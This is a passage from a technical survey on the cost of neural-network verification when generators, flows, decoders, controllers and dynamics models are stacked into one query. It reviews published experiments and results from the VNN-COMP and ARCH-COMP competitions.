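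No verifier proved any property of the clothing classifier alone, so there is no baseline for the proofs found with the decoder in front. In that setup, one of the verifiers, nnenum, produced 25 proofs in 100 runs, presumably because some properties fail on noise but hold on pictures of clothes. Input splitting also takes little computation with only two latent variables. Toledo and colleagues left the verifiers out of their later experiments because the tools didn't scale to the larger networks and generators.

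### Proof times as the region grows

Measuring the cost of proofs requires properties that are true. In *VeriFlow*, Abu Zaid, Neider and Yalçıner (2024) chose such properties because a solver could otherwise stop early, after exploring very little of the search space.

Their added network is a flow, an invertible network that turns random noise into images. Each of its main layers keeps one part of its input, u, and changes the rest, v, to v + m(u), where m is a small ReLU network. Subtracting m(u) undoes the change. These layers preserve volume, so the most likely noise always becomes the most likely images. With a suitable noise distribution, a few linear constraints on the noise can select the most typical 1% of images, for example, which an ordinary autoencoder doesn't allow.

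They joined a flow with three such layers of 100 neurons to digit classifiers with 1 to 15 layers, using 10 × 10 images. The verifier had to prove that the classifier labels every image from a given region as a zero. Marabou's running time grew only linearly with the classifier's depth, and every proof took seconds.

But the region in the depth experiment was only part of the most typical 1%. When Abu Zaid and colleagues kept the one-layer classifier and enlarged the region, Marabou's time rose steeply until it hit the 200-second limit. ERAN, an incomplete verifier, still needed only 20 milliseconds at that size. They suspect that Marabou's initial bounds make the rest of the problem trivial on small regions but not on larger ones. If so, most ReLUs in the depth experiment were stable, and extra layers added computation but few cases. The linear growth may therefore not hold on larger regions.

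Unlike a decoder, a flow does not make input splitting easier than it is on the images themselves, because a flow is invertible and so needs as many noise variables as there are pixels.

In *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022) also obtained fewer proofs on larger regions. Their generators alter a given image, for example by rotating it or adding fog, and a bound δ on the latent variables limits the size of the change. Each generator ends in one sigmoid per output value, or 784 for a digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph.

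A sigmoid is curved, so no finite number of splits makes it exactly linear. The method starts with one straight line above each sigmoid and one below it. If the solver finds a counterexample that doesn't hold on the real network, the method adds a bound made of two line segments to sigmoids whose values in that counterexample are wrong. It adds at most 30 of these bounds in the first round and doubles the limit each round after that. This keeps detail that most proofs don't need out of the solver's query.

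For each type of change, they took 100 images that the classifier labels correctly and counted how many proofs succeeded:

| Images | Change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| Photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |
| Photographs | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |

The average time for rotations rose from 39 seconds at the smallest δ to 178 at the largest. The number of proofs depends heavily on the type of change. At δ = 0.5 it ranges from 11 to 94 for photographs, even though the generators all have the same number of sigmoids. A lower count can mean that the classifier fails on more images or that the proof was too hard, so the counts don't measure cost alone.

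A fair baseline is hard to construct for these queries because the generator defines "fog" or "rotation", so removing it changes the property.

### Changing the size of the decoder

When experimenters can't remove the added network, they can still vary its size. Hanspal and Lomuscio (2023) did this in *Efficient Verification of Neural Networks against LVM-based Specifications*, and their results come closest to a controlled comparison. They used decoders of different sizes with the same classifier, verifier and 100 starting queries. The classifier predicts gender from photographs of faces. For each query, the verifier checks whether the prediction stays the same for every image that the decoder produces from points between the encodings of two photographs.

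| Image size | Decoder | Activations in the query | Proved (mean time) | Counterexample (mean time) | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | Small | 5,000 | 61 (6.8 s) | 39 (3.9 s) | 0 |
| 64 × 64 | Medium | 27,000 | 64 (22.3 s) | 29 (31.6 s) | 7 |
| 64 × 64 | Large | 200,000 | 0 | 42 (370 s) | 58 |
| 128 × 128 | Small | 86,000 | 59 (32.8 s) | 41 (20 s) | 0 |
| 128 × 128 | Medium | 100,000 | 66 (35.3 s) | 22 (23.5 s) | 12 |
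| 128 × 128 | Large | 475,000 | 0 | 21 (410 s) | 79 |

(The paper gives 6,000 ReLUs for the smaller classifier alone, so the figure of 5,000 for the whole query can't be right.)

With the large decoder, the verifier found 42 and 21 counterexamples at the two image sizes but proved nothing at either, even though it had more time. Undecided queries took more than 800 seconds on average, compared with about 64 with the medium decoder. Since the classifier didn't change, the larger decoder must be the reason the verifier lost all its proofs. A high rate of counterexamples can therefore give a misleading impression of how well a verifier handles a query.

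Bigger decoders are used because they draw more realistic images. The three decoders for the smaller images scored 219, 107 and 90 on a standard measure of realism, where lower is better. No proofs succeeded with the decoder that scored 90, although a proof using it would have been the most meaningful.

The comparison still isn't perfectly controlled, because each decoder generates different images, which slightly changes the property. Hanspal and Lomuscio point out that a decoder too weak to reproduce some variation can make a classifier look robust to it. Some of the small decoder's proofs may be easy for that reason.

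They also tested a pipeline that leaves the decoder out of the query. It attaches an invertible encoder to an inner layer of the classifier, then verifies only the inverse of that encoder and the classifier's remaining layers. On the same face classifiers, it proved between 88 and 99 of the 100 queries, in less than three seconds on average, and left none undecided. But the query also omits the classifier's early layers, so the time saved doesn't come only from removing the decoder.

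### The missing controlled comparison

In 2026, Abu Zaid and colleagues published a new version of their paper that compares a stacked query with single-network ones. The stacked query contains a flow and two copies of a small digit classifier. One copy takes an image x generated by the flow, the other takes any image within ε of x, and the two copies must agree. The single-network queries are ordinary local robustness checks.

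The classifier is robust at ε = 0.001, and Marabou took 3.7 seconds to prove the stacked query, about as long as 170 local proofs. The classifier isn't robust at ε = 0.1, and finding a counterexample to the stacked query took about as long as finding 23 local counterexamples. The slowdown from stacking was therefore about seven times as large for proofs as for counterexamples.

Besides the flow, the stacked query has a second copy of the classifier and covers a whole region of images at once, so the factor of 170 doesn't isolate the effect of adding a flow. Abu Zaid and colleagues report "erratic behavior" from the tool when it handled several networks, so they used a small box that held less than 1% of the intended region. They couldn't try alpha-beta-CROWN on the stacked query because alpha-beta-CROWN didn't support that kind of property.

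A controlled comparison would first time the proof of a true property of f on a fixed region, using f alone. It would then add a specification network g whose condition holds everywhere in that region. The property would still be true and cover the same inputs, so any extra time would be due to g. A further run, with a condition that excludes part of the region, would measure how much time g can save by narrowing the search.

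None of these studies does this, and no published experiment seems to, whether the added network is a detector, an autoencoder or a vision-language model. Such an experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Li and Nguyen's control networks for ReluSplitter, which had extra stable neurons, served much the same purpose.

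## Measured error growth in chained generators, controllers and dynamics

Control loops allow a cleaner measurement than the detector and decoder studies, because a verifier can put one, two or three copies of the same networks into a query without changing the property. In the loops described here, a controller network reads a camera image and picks a command, the vehicle moves, and the camera takes the next image.

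### An image generator in place of the camera

Nobody can write down the set of all images a camera might take from a given position. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, trained a generator to replace the camera of an aircraft taxiing along a runway. (This is Sydney Katz, not the Guy Katz of Reluplex.) Two numbers describe the aircraft's state: its distance p from the centre line and the angle θ between its heading and the runway. The generator takes p, θ and two latent variables, which cover other differences between images, such as whether a painted dash is in view. It outputs a greyscale image of 8 × 16 pixels. The controller estimates p and θ from this image and sets the steering angle φ, in degrees, to

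φ = −0.74 × (estimated p) − 0.44 × (estimated θ).

Joined in series, the two networks have four inputs instead of 128 pixels, so a verifier can split the inputs.

Katz and colleagues divided the possible states into a grid of 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier computed the smallest and largest steering angle over all states in the cell and all latent values. They then used the equations of motion to turn these ranges into a box of possible next states, and counted every cell the box touched as reachable from the original cell. They could follow these links over as many steps as necessary to find which cells could lead off the runway, without querying the network again.

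This analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it, provided its initial heading error is reasonably small. The proof covers only images the generator can produce. To check how much that leaves out, the researchers also used a verifier to find the closest image the generator can make to each training image.

### One-step and multi-step error

Cai and colleagues used this method as their baseline and traced its looseness to two sources.

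One-step error is the gap between the true set of next states and the set the verifier computes for one control period. Much of it comes from bounding the command separately from the state. Suppose a position x lies between 0 and 1 and the controller moves the vehicle by −x/2. The next position is x/2, which lies between 0 and 0.5. A verifier that keeps only the command's range, −0.5 to 0, must pair every command with every position, so it computes a range three times as wide, from −0.5 to 1. *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2021) reports large errors from analysing the network and the dynamics separately, for the same reason.

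Multi-step error comes from rounding the computed set up to whole grid cells before the next step. If a cell spans 0 to 1, even an exactly computed range of 0 to 0.5 is rounded back up to 0 to 1. The next step then starts from the same range as the last one, so the vehicle never appears to get closer to 0.

Cai and colleagues added the equations of motion to the query to reduce one-step error. This method, which they call composition, lets the verifier link each command to the states that cause it. To reduce multi-step error, they used unrolling, which repeats the generator, controller and motion several times in one query and rounds only at the end.

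### Aircraft taxiing

They first appended the taxiing equations to the networks as an extra layer, but alpha-beta-CROWN failed on the combined network. The change in heading is proportional to tan φ, which grows without limit as φ approaches 90 degrees. If the controller's estimates are accurate, φ stays within about 21 degrees on this grid, where the tangent is below 0.4. But the verifier has to bound φ before it can relax the tangent, and its first bounds extended past 90 degrees. The tangent has no finite bounds over that range, so neither did the next heading. ReLUs don't cause this problem because finite bounds on a ReLU's input always give finite bounds on its output.

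They switched to nnenum, which can compute the exact output set of a ReLU network in pieces and keep each piece linked to the inputs that produce it. They modeled the motion with a linear approximation and a bound on its error.

| | Baseline | One composed step | Two unrolled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells reachable from one starting cell, at step 2 | 55 | 40 | 25 |
| Cells still reachable at convergence | 661 | 383 | 240 |
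| Time to convergence | 22 s | 22 s | 26 s |

These runs started from all states within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the runway's direction. At convergence, when the set of reachable cells has stopped changing, the baseline's set is 175% larger than the two-step set.

None of the three sets grows without limit, because the controller steers the aircraft back towards the centre line. This shrinks old errors at every step, as expected from the error recurrence when sensitivity is below 1. Looseness matters more under harder conditions. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less trained controller, which steers back more slowly, the baseline failed but the other two methods succeeded.

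### Emergency braking

In the second case study, a car has to stop before it hits a stationary vehicle. The state consists of the distance (up to 60 metres) and the speed (up to 30 metres per second), divided into a grid of 100 × 100 cells. The generator takes the distance and four latent variables and produces a 32 × 32 image. The controller estimates the distance from the image, combines it with the true speed, and sets the brakes 20 times a second. Simulations found crashes starting from 3,463 of the cells, which left 6,537 that might be safe.

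The equations of motion are linear here, so alpha-beta-CROWN could handle them as a layer. With a convolutional controller, one-step queries proved no cells safe, two-step queries proved 384 safe, and three-step queries proved 2,669 safe.

The one-step method couldn't even prove that a car almost 60 metres from the obstacle, moving at no more than 0.3 metres per second, would stop in time. The car moves at most 1.5 centimetres in one step, but the cells are 60 centimetres long. Once the computed set touches the next cell, rounding places the car as much as 60 centimetres closer. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, the car appears to have reached the obstacle.

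Rounding can also hide the car's braking. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives constants for this car that imply a deceleration of 2.5 m/s² with no braking and 7.9 m/s² with full braking. Each row of the grid covers 0.3 m/s, so a car at the top of a row has to lose that much speed between roundings to leave the row. Doing so in one step of 0.05 seconds takes a deceleration of 6 m/s², which requires nearly two-thirds of the full braking command. Over two steps it takes 3 m/s², and over three steps 2 m/s², which the car exceeds without braking.

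Cai and colleagues also lowered the control frequency, which makes each step longer. Arranging their results by the time between roundings shows a clear pattern:

| Time between roundings | Control frequency | Steps per query | Cells proved safe | Cells undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 20 Hz | 1 | 0 | 6,537 |
| 0.1 s | 20 Hz | 2 | 384 | 6,153 |
| 0.1 s | 10 Hz | 1 | 390 | 6,089 |
| 0.15 s | 20 Hz | 3 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
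| 0.2 s | 10 Hz | 2 | 2,892 | 3,587 |
| 0.2 s | 5 Hz | 1 | 2,859 | 3,524 |
| 0.3 s | 10 Hz | 3 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 0.4 s | 5 Hz | 2 | 5,883 | 500 |
| 0.6 s | 5 Hz | 3 | 6,035 | 348 |

(The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 Hz and 20 Hz. The figures here follow the main text.)

The number of cells proved depends almost entirely on the time between roundings. Queries with two steps at 20 Hz and one step at 10 Hz both cover 0.1 seconds and prove almost the same number of cells, although the first contains twice as many networks. With three-step queries, the undecided share falls from 38.7% at 20 Hz to 7.4% at 10 Hz and 3.5% at 5 Hz. But lowering the frequency also makes the car slightly less safe, as the number of cells with simulated crashes rises to 3,521 at 10 Hz and 3,617 at 5 Hz.

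A transformer controller gave nearly the same results as the convolutional one at 10 Hz, with 390, 2,890 and 5,707 cells proved for one, two and three steps. The transformer system's generator and controller together have 22 convolutional layers and two self-attention layers, compared with eight convolutional layers in the smaller system, and its colour images have 3,072 values each. Rounding to the grid seems to have mattered far more than looseness inside the networks, because the larger networks should have done noticeably worse if that looseness had decided which cells could be proved.

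The networks may have added so little looseness because the queries allowed very little variation between images. The generators use latent values drawn from a standard normal distribution, but the queries restricted each of the four values to ±0.01. Random draws would all fall within that range about four times in a billion. The taxiing queries covered much more of their generator's range, with latent values up to ±0.8 out of ±1.

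Higher frequencies also make the taxiing system harder to verify. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time*, ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak (2024) found that the share of cells they could verify fell from 90% at 1 Hz to 76% at 10 Hz and to zero at 100 Hz. They then replaced the networks in each cell with a linear formula plus an error margin and treated control as continuous, which brought the share back to 84%. That figure isn't fully proved, because existing verifiers couldn't settle whether the error margin was large enough in about 80% of the cells, even when alpha-beta-CROWN had 12 hours per query.

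### What each extra step costs

The layer sizes that Cai and colleagues list for the convolutional braking system imply about 46,000 ReLUs in the generator and 8,400 in the controller. A three-step query therefore contains about 163,000 ReLUs. It also has 14 inputs, compared with 6 for a one-step query, because each new image adds four latent variables.

They report these total computing times for all cells, in hours:

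| System | One step | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | 51 | 3,955 | not run |
| Braking, convolutional | 125 | 169 | 374 |
| Braking, transformer | 2,631 | 3,113 | 3,609 |

The experiments ran on a mix of machines, so small differences in runtime are not very informative. Adding the second step made the taxiing analysis take 77 times as long, but the analysis of the convolutional braking system took only about a third longer. This gap is probably due to the type of analysis. An exact analysis of two steps may have to follow each piece of the first copy's output through many pieces of the second, whereas bound propagation goes through the longer network as a whole and splits only where necessary.

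Cai and colleagues stopped at two steps for taxiing and three for braking. They explain that beyond three steps, verifying the combined network with alpha-beta-CROWN takes too long to be practical. Up to that point, the extra time was worthwhile. For the convolutional system at 10 Hz, using three steps instead of one took three times as long and proved almost fifteen times as many cells.

The worst-case numbers of sign patterns multiply when three steps share one query, as in any stacked query, whereas they only add up across three separate queries. The answers to separate queries can also be reused for every path through the same cell. But each separate query starts from a set that is already too large, and splitting inside a later query cannot remove states that an earlier one wrongly included.

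### Proving the undecided cells

Akinwande and colleagues have since settled all 10,000 cells of the 20 Hz braking system, using the same generator. Of the 3,868 cells that three-step unrolling had left undecided, 3,867 were safe and one was unsafe, so almost all of them were undecided because the bounds were loose.

Their method follows each cell separately for up to 238 steps and passes the computed box to the next step without rounding it to the grid. This alone proved 2,208 cells, whereas one-step queries with rounding had proved none. Tuning the relaxations and splitting cells proved 551 more. Unrolling then added only 3, and the researchers don't yet know why it helped so little.

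The remaining 3,774 proofs came from working backwards. The verifier computes which states could lead to a collision in the time left, then shows that the box it has reached contains none of them. The verifier therefore doesn't have to propagate one growing box to the end.

The whole job took 1,043 GPU-hours, about 1,030 of them on the cells that unrolling had left undecided. It also didn't extend to the large colour-image generator, whose query at 20 Hz didn't fit in the memory of an Nvidia H100 GPU.

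With a much smaller image model, Akinwande and colleagues compared three networks that estimate distance from an image. In about 10 GPU-hours per network, they proved 120 cells with a convolutional network of 98,000 parameters, 55 with an attention network of 112,000, and 10 with an attention network of 1.73 million. The largest network was the hardest to verify, but its distance estimates were more than twice as accurate as the others'.

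### When to restart from a box

Control researchers call the step-by-step approach concrete reachability and the unrolled approach symbolic reachability. Many tools mix the two, and where they place the restarts makes a large difference.

*TTT* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) uses an algorithm to choose how many steps each symbolic query covers. The algorithm starts with queries from the initial set and makes them one step longer each time, until a longer one would exceed the time budget. It then covers the remaining steps in jumps of roughly equal length, restarting from a box after each jump. It spends so much time at the start because early errors have the most steps left in which to grow.

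For a car whose controller has 100 neurons and reads the state directly, restarting at every step took 10 seconds and produced boxes with 37.7 times the total volume of boxes drawn around a million simulated states. A mix tuned by hand took 400 seconds and reduced this ratio to 4.9, while the automatic mix took 117 seconds and reduced it to 3.9. Volume multiplies the errors of all the state variables, so these ratios overstate the error in any one direction. By width, the boxes were 1.88 times as large as those around the simulated states with a restart at every step, and 1.28 times as large with the automatic mix.

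*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) uses one-step boxes by default and keeps the symbolic chain only for steps where the safety check fails. This saves time when the boxes are good enough, but boxes fit some motions poorly. If a vehicle's turning rotates a square set of states by 45 degrees, the smallest axis-aligned box around it has twice the square's area. On a benchmark with this kind of turning, the paper's tool took 79 seconds, while CORA took 13. CORA passes zonotopes from one step to the next, and these can rotate with the set. A verifier that restarts often therefore loses less precision if it restarts from a shape that fits the set better than a box.

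### The 2026 ARCH competition

Most current tools for control loops work this way. The ARCH workshop on verifying continuous and hybrid systems runs a yearly friendly competition for them. In 2026, four tools attempted 12 benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, 2026). CORA passes on polynomial zonotopes, which can also have curved edges. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models, which are polynomials with an error interval, and immrax uses intervals and polytopes.

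The networks are far smaller than those in the camera studies. No controller has more than about a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, and none takes images as input, so the loop contains no generators. Even so, several benchmarks remain hard, and the set of solved instances has hardly changed since 2025.

One of the hardest is CartPole, in which a controller balances a pole on a moving cart. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so the property's ten-second span contains 500 control steps. Only CORA proved the property, and only after the range of each starting variable was cut to 40% of its original width. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the high control frequency makes the bounds looser, which fits the braking and taxiing results.

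Splitting the starting set can make up for a lot of looseness, but it takes time. CROWN-Reach took 3,466 seconds to prove the quadrotor benchmark, which has 50 control steps, by splitting the starting set into 1,024 parts. CORA proved it in 33 seconds. JuliaReach could prove it only for a starting set a hundred times narrower in each direction.

A navigation benchmark comes closest to isolating the effect of the network itself. It has two controllers that steer a robot around an obstacle for 30 control steps. One was trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The other was trained on whole sets of nearby states instead of single points, which makes the network respond less sharply to small changes in its input. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the ordinary controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the set-trained one. CROWN-Reach took 135 and 22 seconds, and JuliaReach could verify only the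 set-trained controller. Both networks have the same number of neurons and run for the same number of steps, so the difference must come from their trained weights.

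## How stacked benchmarks fare in the verifier competition

Most of the studies so far tested one or two verifiers on networks the researchers built themselves. VNN-COMP runs many tools on the same queries, using machines of equal cost. Seven of its benchmarks join several networks, or join a network to a formula that evaluates its output.

### Rules and scoring

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a benchmark is a set of related instances. A tool earns 10 points for each correct answer, whether it proves the property or finds a counterexample. It earns nothing for a timeout, a crash or "unknown", and loses 150 points for a wrong answer. The organisers rescale each benchmark so that the best tool gets 100. A score of 100 therefore means only that no other tool did better, and the winner may still have failed to solve most instances.

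Speed matters only up to the time limit. The organisers stopped giving a bonus for fast answers in 2024, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024), in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*, explain, and later editions kept that rule. The limits within one benchmark may add up to six hours, which allows six instances of an hour each or 100 instances of 3.6 minutes. (The 2026 list nevertheless gives LinearizeNN 15 hours and ml4acopf 11.5.)

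The organisers check a counterexample by running it through the original network. They have no such check for proofs, so a claimed proof counts unless another tool finds a counterexample. A proof is therefore less certain when only one tool produces it. In the 2025 benchmark SoundnessBench, every instance has a deliberately hidden counterexample. Kaulen and colleagues list 12 incorrect proofs by NeuralSAT and 18 by CORA on this benchmark.

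### What the benchmarks join together

Three of the benchmarks put an image generator in front of another network.

In cGAN, the discriminator receives the generated picture of a vehicle and outputs a score for how real the picture looks and an estimate of the distance. The property concerns only the distance estimate. If the generator's input distance lies in a small range, the estimate must lie in a slightly wider range with the same centre. The benchmark includes convolutional networks and vision transformers, with images of 32 × 32 or 64 × 64 pixels.

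In dist-shift, a generator from Wu and colleagues shears a handwritten digit, and a classifier must still recognise it. The original image is fixed, and only the latent values that control the shear can vary, within a ball around an average value.

LinearizeNN uses the generator and controller from the aircraft taxiing study. ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues approximated this pair with linear formulas, one for each small region of states. The verifier must show that the networks' output in a region stays within a given margin of the formula for that region.

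Two benchmarks are about control without images. LSNC-ReLU combines a controller, a Lyapunov function V, and a small network trained to imitate a drone's motion in two dimensions. The verifier must certify stability for states in a ring c₁ < V(x) < c₂. In cersyve, the main network is a safety certificate, a function that marks some states as safe. Every marked state must satisfy the safety constraints, and the system must never move from a marked state to an unmarked one. The query also includes the dynamics and the control policy, since the next state depends on them.

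In ml4acopf, a ReLU network predicts how to run a power grid for a given demand, and an untrained second part, the evaluator, computes how badly that prediction violates the grid's physical and engineering limits. The evaluator's formulas use sines, cosines, squares and sigmoids. The benchmark's proposers built these formulas into the network file because VNN-LIB 1.0 had no trigonometric functions.

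NN4Sys contains networks that replace parts of ordinary computer systems. One type predicts where a database stores a record, another predicts how many records match a search, and a third chooses the quality of a video stream. Some properties for the last two types are about monotonicity, so the verifier must compare the network's outputs for two inputs. The other properties limit the prediction error for a single input.

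### Results in 2025

The results below are listed as proved / refuted / left open. The average time limits come from Ladner and colleagues' list for 2026, when each benchmark had the same number of instances as in 2025.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Instances | Average limit | alpha-beta-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 17 min | 9 / 12 / 0 | 9 / 12 / 0 | 9 / 12 / 0 | 5 / 11 / 5 |
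| LinearizeNN | 203,000 | 4 | 60 | 15 min | 59 / 1 / 0 | 59 / 1 / 0 | 59 / 1 / 0 | 40 / 1 / 19 |
| dist-shift | 342,000–855,000 | 792 | 72 | 5 min | 65 / 7 / 0 | 65 / 7 / 0 | 64 / 7 / 1 | 50 / 4 / 18 |
| cersyve | 1,000–4,000 | 2–6 | 12 | 1.5 min | 6 / 6 / 0 | 4 / 6 / 2 | 2 / 6 / 4 | 0 / 3 / 9 |
| ml4acopf | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 10 min | 58 / 5 / 6 | not entered | 36 / 3 / 30 | 17 / 0 / 52 |
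| NN4Sys | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 2 min | 194 / 0 / 0 | 120 / 0 / 74 | 40 / 0 / 154 | 17 / 0 / 177 |
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 | 0.5 min | 68 / 12 / 0 | not entered | no results | not entered |

NNV is a verifier from Vanderbilt University. "Left open" includes crashes and unsupported networks as well as timeouts, so a high number doesn't always mean the search was too large. Kaulen and colleagues also scored the competition with a tolerance of one millionth when checking counterexamples, and none of these numbers changed.

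The table leaves out SobolBox, although it scored well on several of these benchmarks. SobolBox samples inputs, uses an optimiser to look for more extreme outputs, and reports UNSAT if none of the outputs it found violates the property. The competition counts this as a proof if no other tool refutes it, and credited SobolBox with 54 such proofs on ml4acopf and 107 on NN4Sys.

### What makes a benchmark hard

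Alpha-beta-CROWN left only six of these 508 instances unsolved, so its results are little help in telling which benchmarks are hardest. Results from PyRAT and NNV distinguish the benchmarks better and rank them in broadly the same order. Both tools did best on cGAN, LinearizeNN and dist-shift, followed by cersyve and ml4acopf, and solved less than a quarter of the NN4Sys instances.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a benchmark is. The largest cGAN network has about 250,000 times as many parameters as the LSNC-ReLU network, but PyRAT, running on a machine without a graphics processor, solved each of the first 16 cGAN instances in less than 11 seconds, including about six seconds of startup time. The results list nothing for PyRAT on LSNC-ReLU, although its team says it entered every benchmark. None of the other tools in the 2025 competition except alpha-beta-CROWN entered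 LSNC-ReLU, so that benchmark may be easier than the table suggests.

The number of free inputs is a better guide than the total. Of dist-shift's 792 inputs, 784 are the fixed pixels of a digit, and the other eight must be the latent values. The three benchmarks that most tools solved therefore have between four and eight free inputs. But cersyve and LSNC-ReLU also have at most six, so input dimension can't explain why fewer tools solved them.

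The size of the region each query covers can explain the difference in results. Each cGAN query covers a small range of distances and latent values, each LinearizeNN query covers a small region of states, and each dist-shift query covers a small ball. A cersyve query covers the whole state space, and an LSNC-ReLU query covers a whole ring around the point where the drone should settle.

Suppose the bounds become tight enough once a box is w wide in every input. A region W wide in each of d inputs then needs roughly (W/w)^d boxes. If the region is no wider than w, one box is enough, whatever the dimension. If it is 10w wide, it needs about 100 boxes with two inputs and a million with six.

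Some of the competition's single-network benchmarks fit this formula:

- VGGNet16 has 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs, but its queries cover only perturbations of a single image, some of them limited to one pixel. Alpha-beta-CROWN solved all 18 instances and PyRAT solved 14.
- TLLVerifyBench has a wide region, with each input between −2 and 2, and networks with up to 67 million parameters. It has only two inputs, and four of the seven tools in the main ranking solved all 32 instances with sound methods.
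- SAT ReLU has at most 35,000 parameters. Each of its networks encodes a random 3-SAT formula, much as in the NP-hardness proof, and each of up to 100 inputs ranges from 0 to 1. PyRAT proved only 9 of the 50 unsatisfiable instances.

However, alpha-beta-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA proved all 50 of those SAT ReLU instances. The box count is a guide to how much computation input splitting requires, and a tool that splits ReLUs well can avoid much of that computation.

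Depth seems to matter less than region size. Convolutional networks and transformers usually have many more layers than the shallow dynamics network in LSNC-ReLU, but most tools solved the benchmarks that contain them. This fits the recurrence for chained networks, because a small enough region keeps most ReLUs stable even in a deep chain.

The effect of activation type is harder to judge. Three tools solved every dist-shift instance, even though its generator uses sigmoids. But ml4acopf, which uses sines, cosines and squares, is the only one of the seven benchmarks where alpha-beta-CROWN left instances unsolved. It also has up to 402 inputs, so the activations may not be the main cause. The activations do seem to limit which tools can take part, since only four tools, including SobolBox, have results on ml4acopf.

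These comparisons can't establish causes because there are only seven benchmarks and they differ in many ways. The safest interpretation is that a stacked query can be easy at almost any network size if few inputs vary, and only slightly.

### What changed in 2026

Two of the benchmarks show how quickly such results can change. The numbers below are proofs only.

| Tool | cersyve, 2025 | cersyve, 2026 | cGAN, 2025 | cGAN, 2026 |
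|---|---|---|---|---|
| alpha-beta-CROWN | 6 | 6 | 9 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 2 | 5 | 9 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 4 | 6 | 9 | 4 |
| NNV | 0 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| CORA | 6 | 5 | no results | 0 |
| nnenum | not entered | 0 | 7 | 0 |

Most tools improved on cersyve. PyRAT's gain may be partly due to hardware, because its team switched from a CPU-only machine to one with a GPU. In 2025, CORA incorrectly reported a proof for an instance that has a counterexample.

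A new tool called SuperSimple is a useful baseline because it doesn't branch. It runs a gradient attack, then computes CROWN-style bounds with tuned slopes, and stops. It found all six cersyve counterexamples but proved none of the six true properties, whereas on ACAS Xu it proved 54 of the 139 true properties. All the cersyve proofs therefore seem to need branching, as expected when the region is the whole state space.

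The benchmark has two versions of each certificate for the same control task, one from before fine-tuning and one from after. The six counterexamples and six proofs probably come from these pairs. If so, fine-tuning made the properties true, and the tools that easily refuted the earlier versions had to prove the later ones. SobolBox, N2v and SuperSimple each found six counterexamples and no proofs.

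The tools proved fewer cGAN instances in 2026. The instances were probably harder, since the benchmark's name changed from cgan2023 to cgan2026, although its description stayed the same. The tools that had done well before still found about as many counterexamples. NNV refuted 11 instances and NeuralSAT refuted 12 in both years, but NNV's proofs fell from five to none and NeuralSAT's from nine to four. The experiments with image decoders showed the same difference between proofs and counterexamples.

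Alpha-beta-CROWN and a newcomer, Vibecheck, did best on cGAN in 2026, each solving 20 of the 21 instances. They also came first and second overall. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, solved all 12 cersyve instances. SobolBox again reported properties as proven without a proof, and other tools refuted two of its cGAN answers.

### Why the solved share can mislead

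Six of the seven tools solved all 60 LinearizeNN instances in the competition, and alpha-beta-CROWN needed at most about 15 minutes. In the study by ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues, about 80% of the cells stayed unsettled, even with 12 hours per query. The benchmark instances must be much easier than a typical cell in the study, so the perfect scores don't show how much of the taxiing system a verifier could cover.

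Benchmark proposers have good reason to select instances, because an instance that every tool solves immediately, or that no tool can solve, doesn't help to rank the tools. For ml4acopf, the proposers adjusted the size of the perturbation and the allowed violation until a simple gradient attack no longer found counterexamples, though alpha-beta-CROWN still found five. The share of instances solved depends on such choices at least as much as on the networks.

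The time limits also depend on the competition's time budget. NN4Sys has 194 instances and six hours, which leaves less than two minutes for each. A company that wanted to verify one safety-critical property could run a verifier for days, so an instance that is unsolved after two minutes may still be solvable.

Teams also know the benchmarks in advance and can prepare for particular ones. The VNN-COMP website asks proposers to generate instances from a random seed, and teams must fix their settings before they see the final instances. NNV's developers say they choose a solving method for each benchmark, while NeuralSAT's say their tool needs no such tuning. Someone with a new stacked query would have to find good settings without this preparation.

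Some teams also wrote benchmarks. The alpha-beta-CROWN team proposed LSNC-ReLU and, with researchers at Northeastern University, NN4Sys. Its lead in 2025 was largest on these two benchmarks. I see no sign of unfairness in this, since teams naturally propose the problems they work on, and the tool had also gained a new method, Clip-and-Verify, that helps with Lyapunov queries. But it makes those results a better measure of what a specialist can achieve than of what an ordinary user can expect. Another reason for caution is that no other tool confirmed any of the 68 proofs on LSNC-ReLU in 2025.

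Xie et al. and Abu Zaid et al. used Marabou for their stacked queries, but the competition can't show how it compares with current tools. Marabou came third in 2024, when it was entered in cGAN, dist-shift, LinearizeNN and NN4Sys, and it didn't compete in 2025 or 2026.

The most important gap is the lack of matched single-network queries. No benchmark tests the cGAN discriminator with and without its generator on the same set of images, or adds a specification network to a property that a tool has already proved. ReluSplitter comes closest, but it doesn't add a second network.

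### Networks in the "if" part

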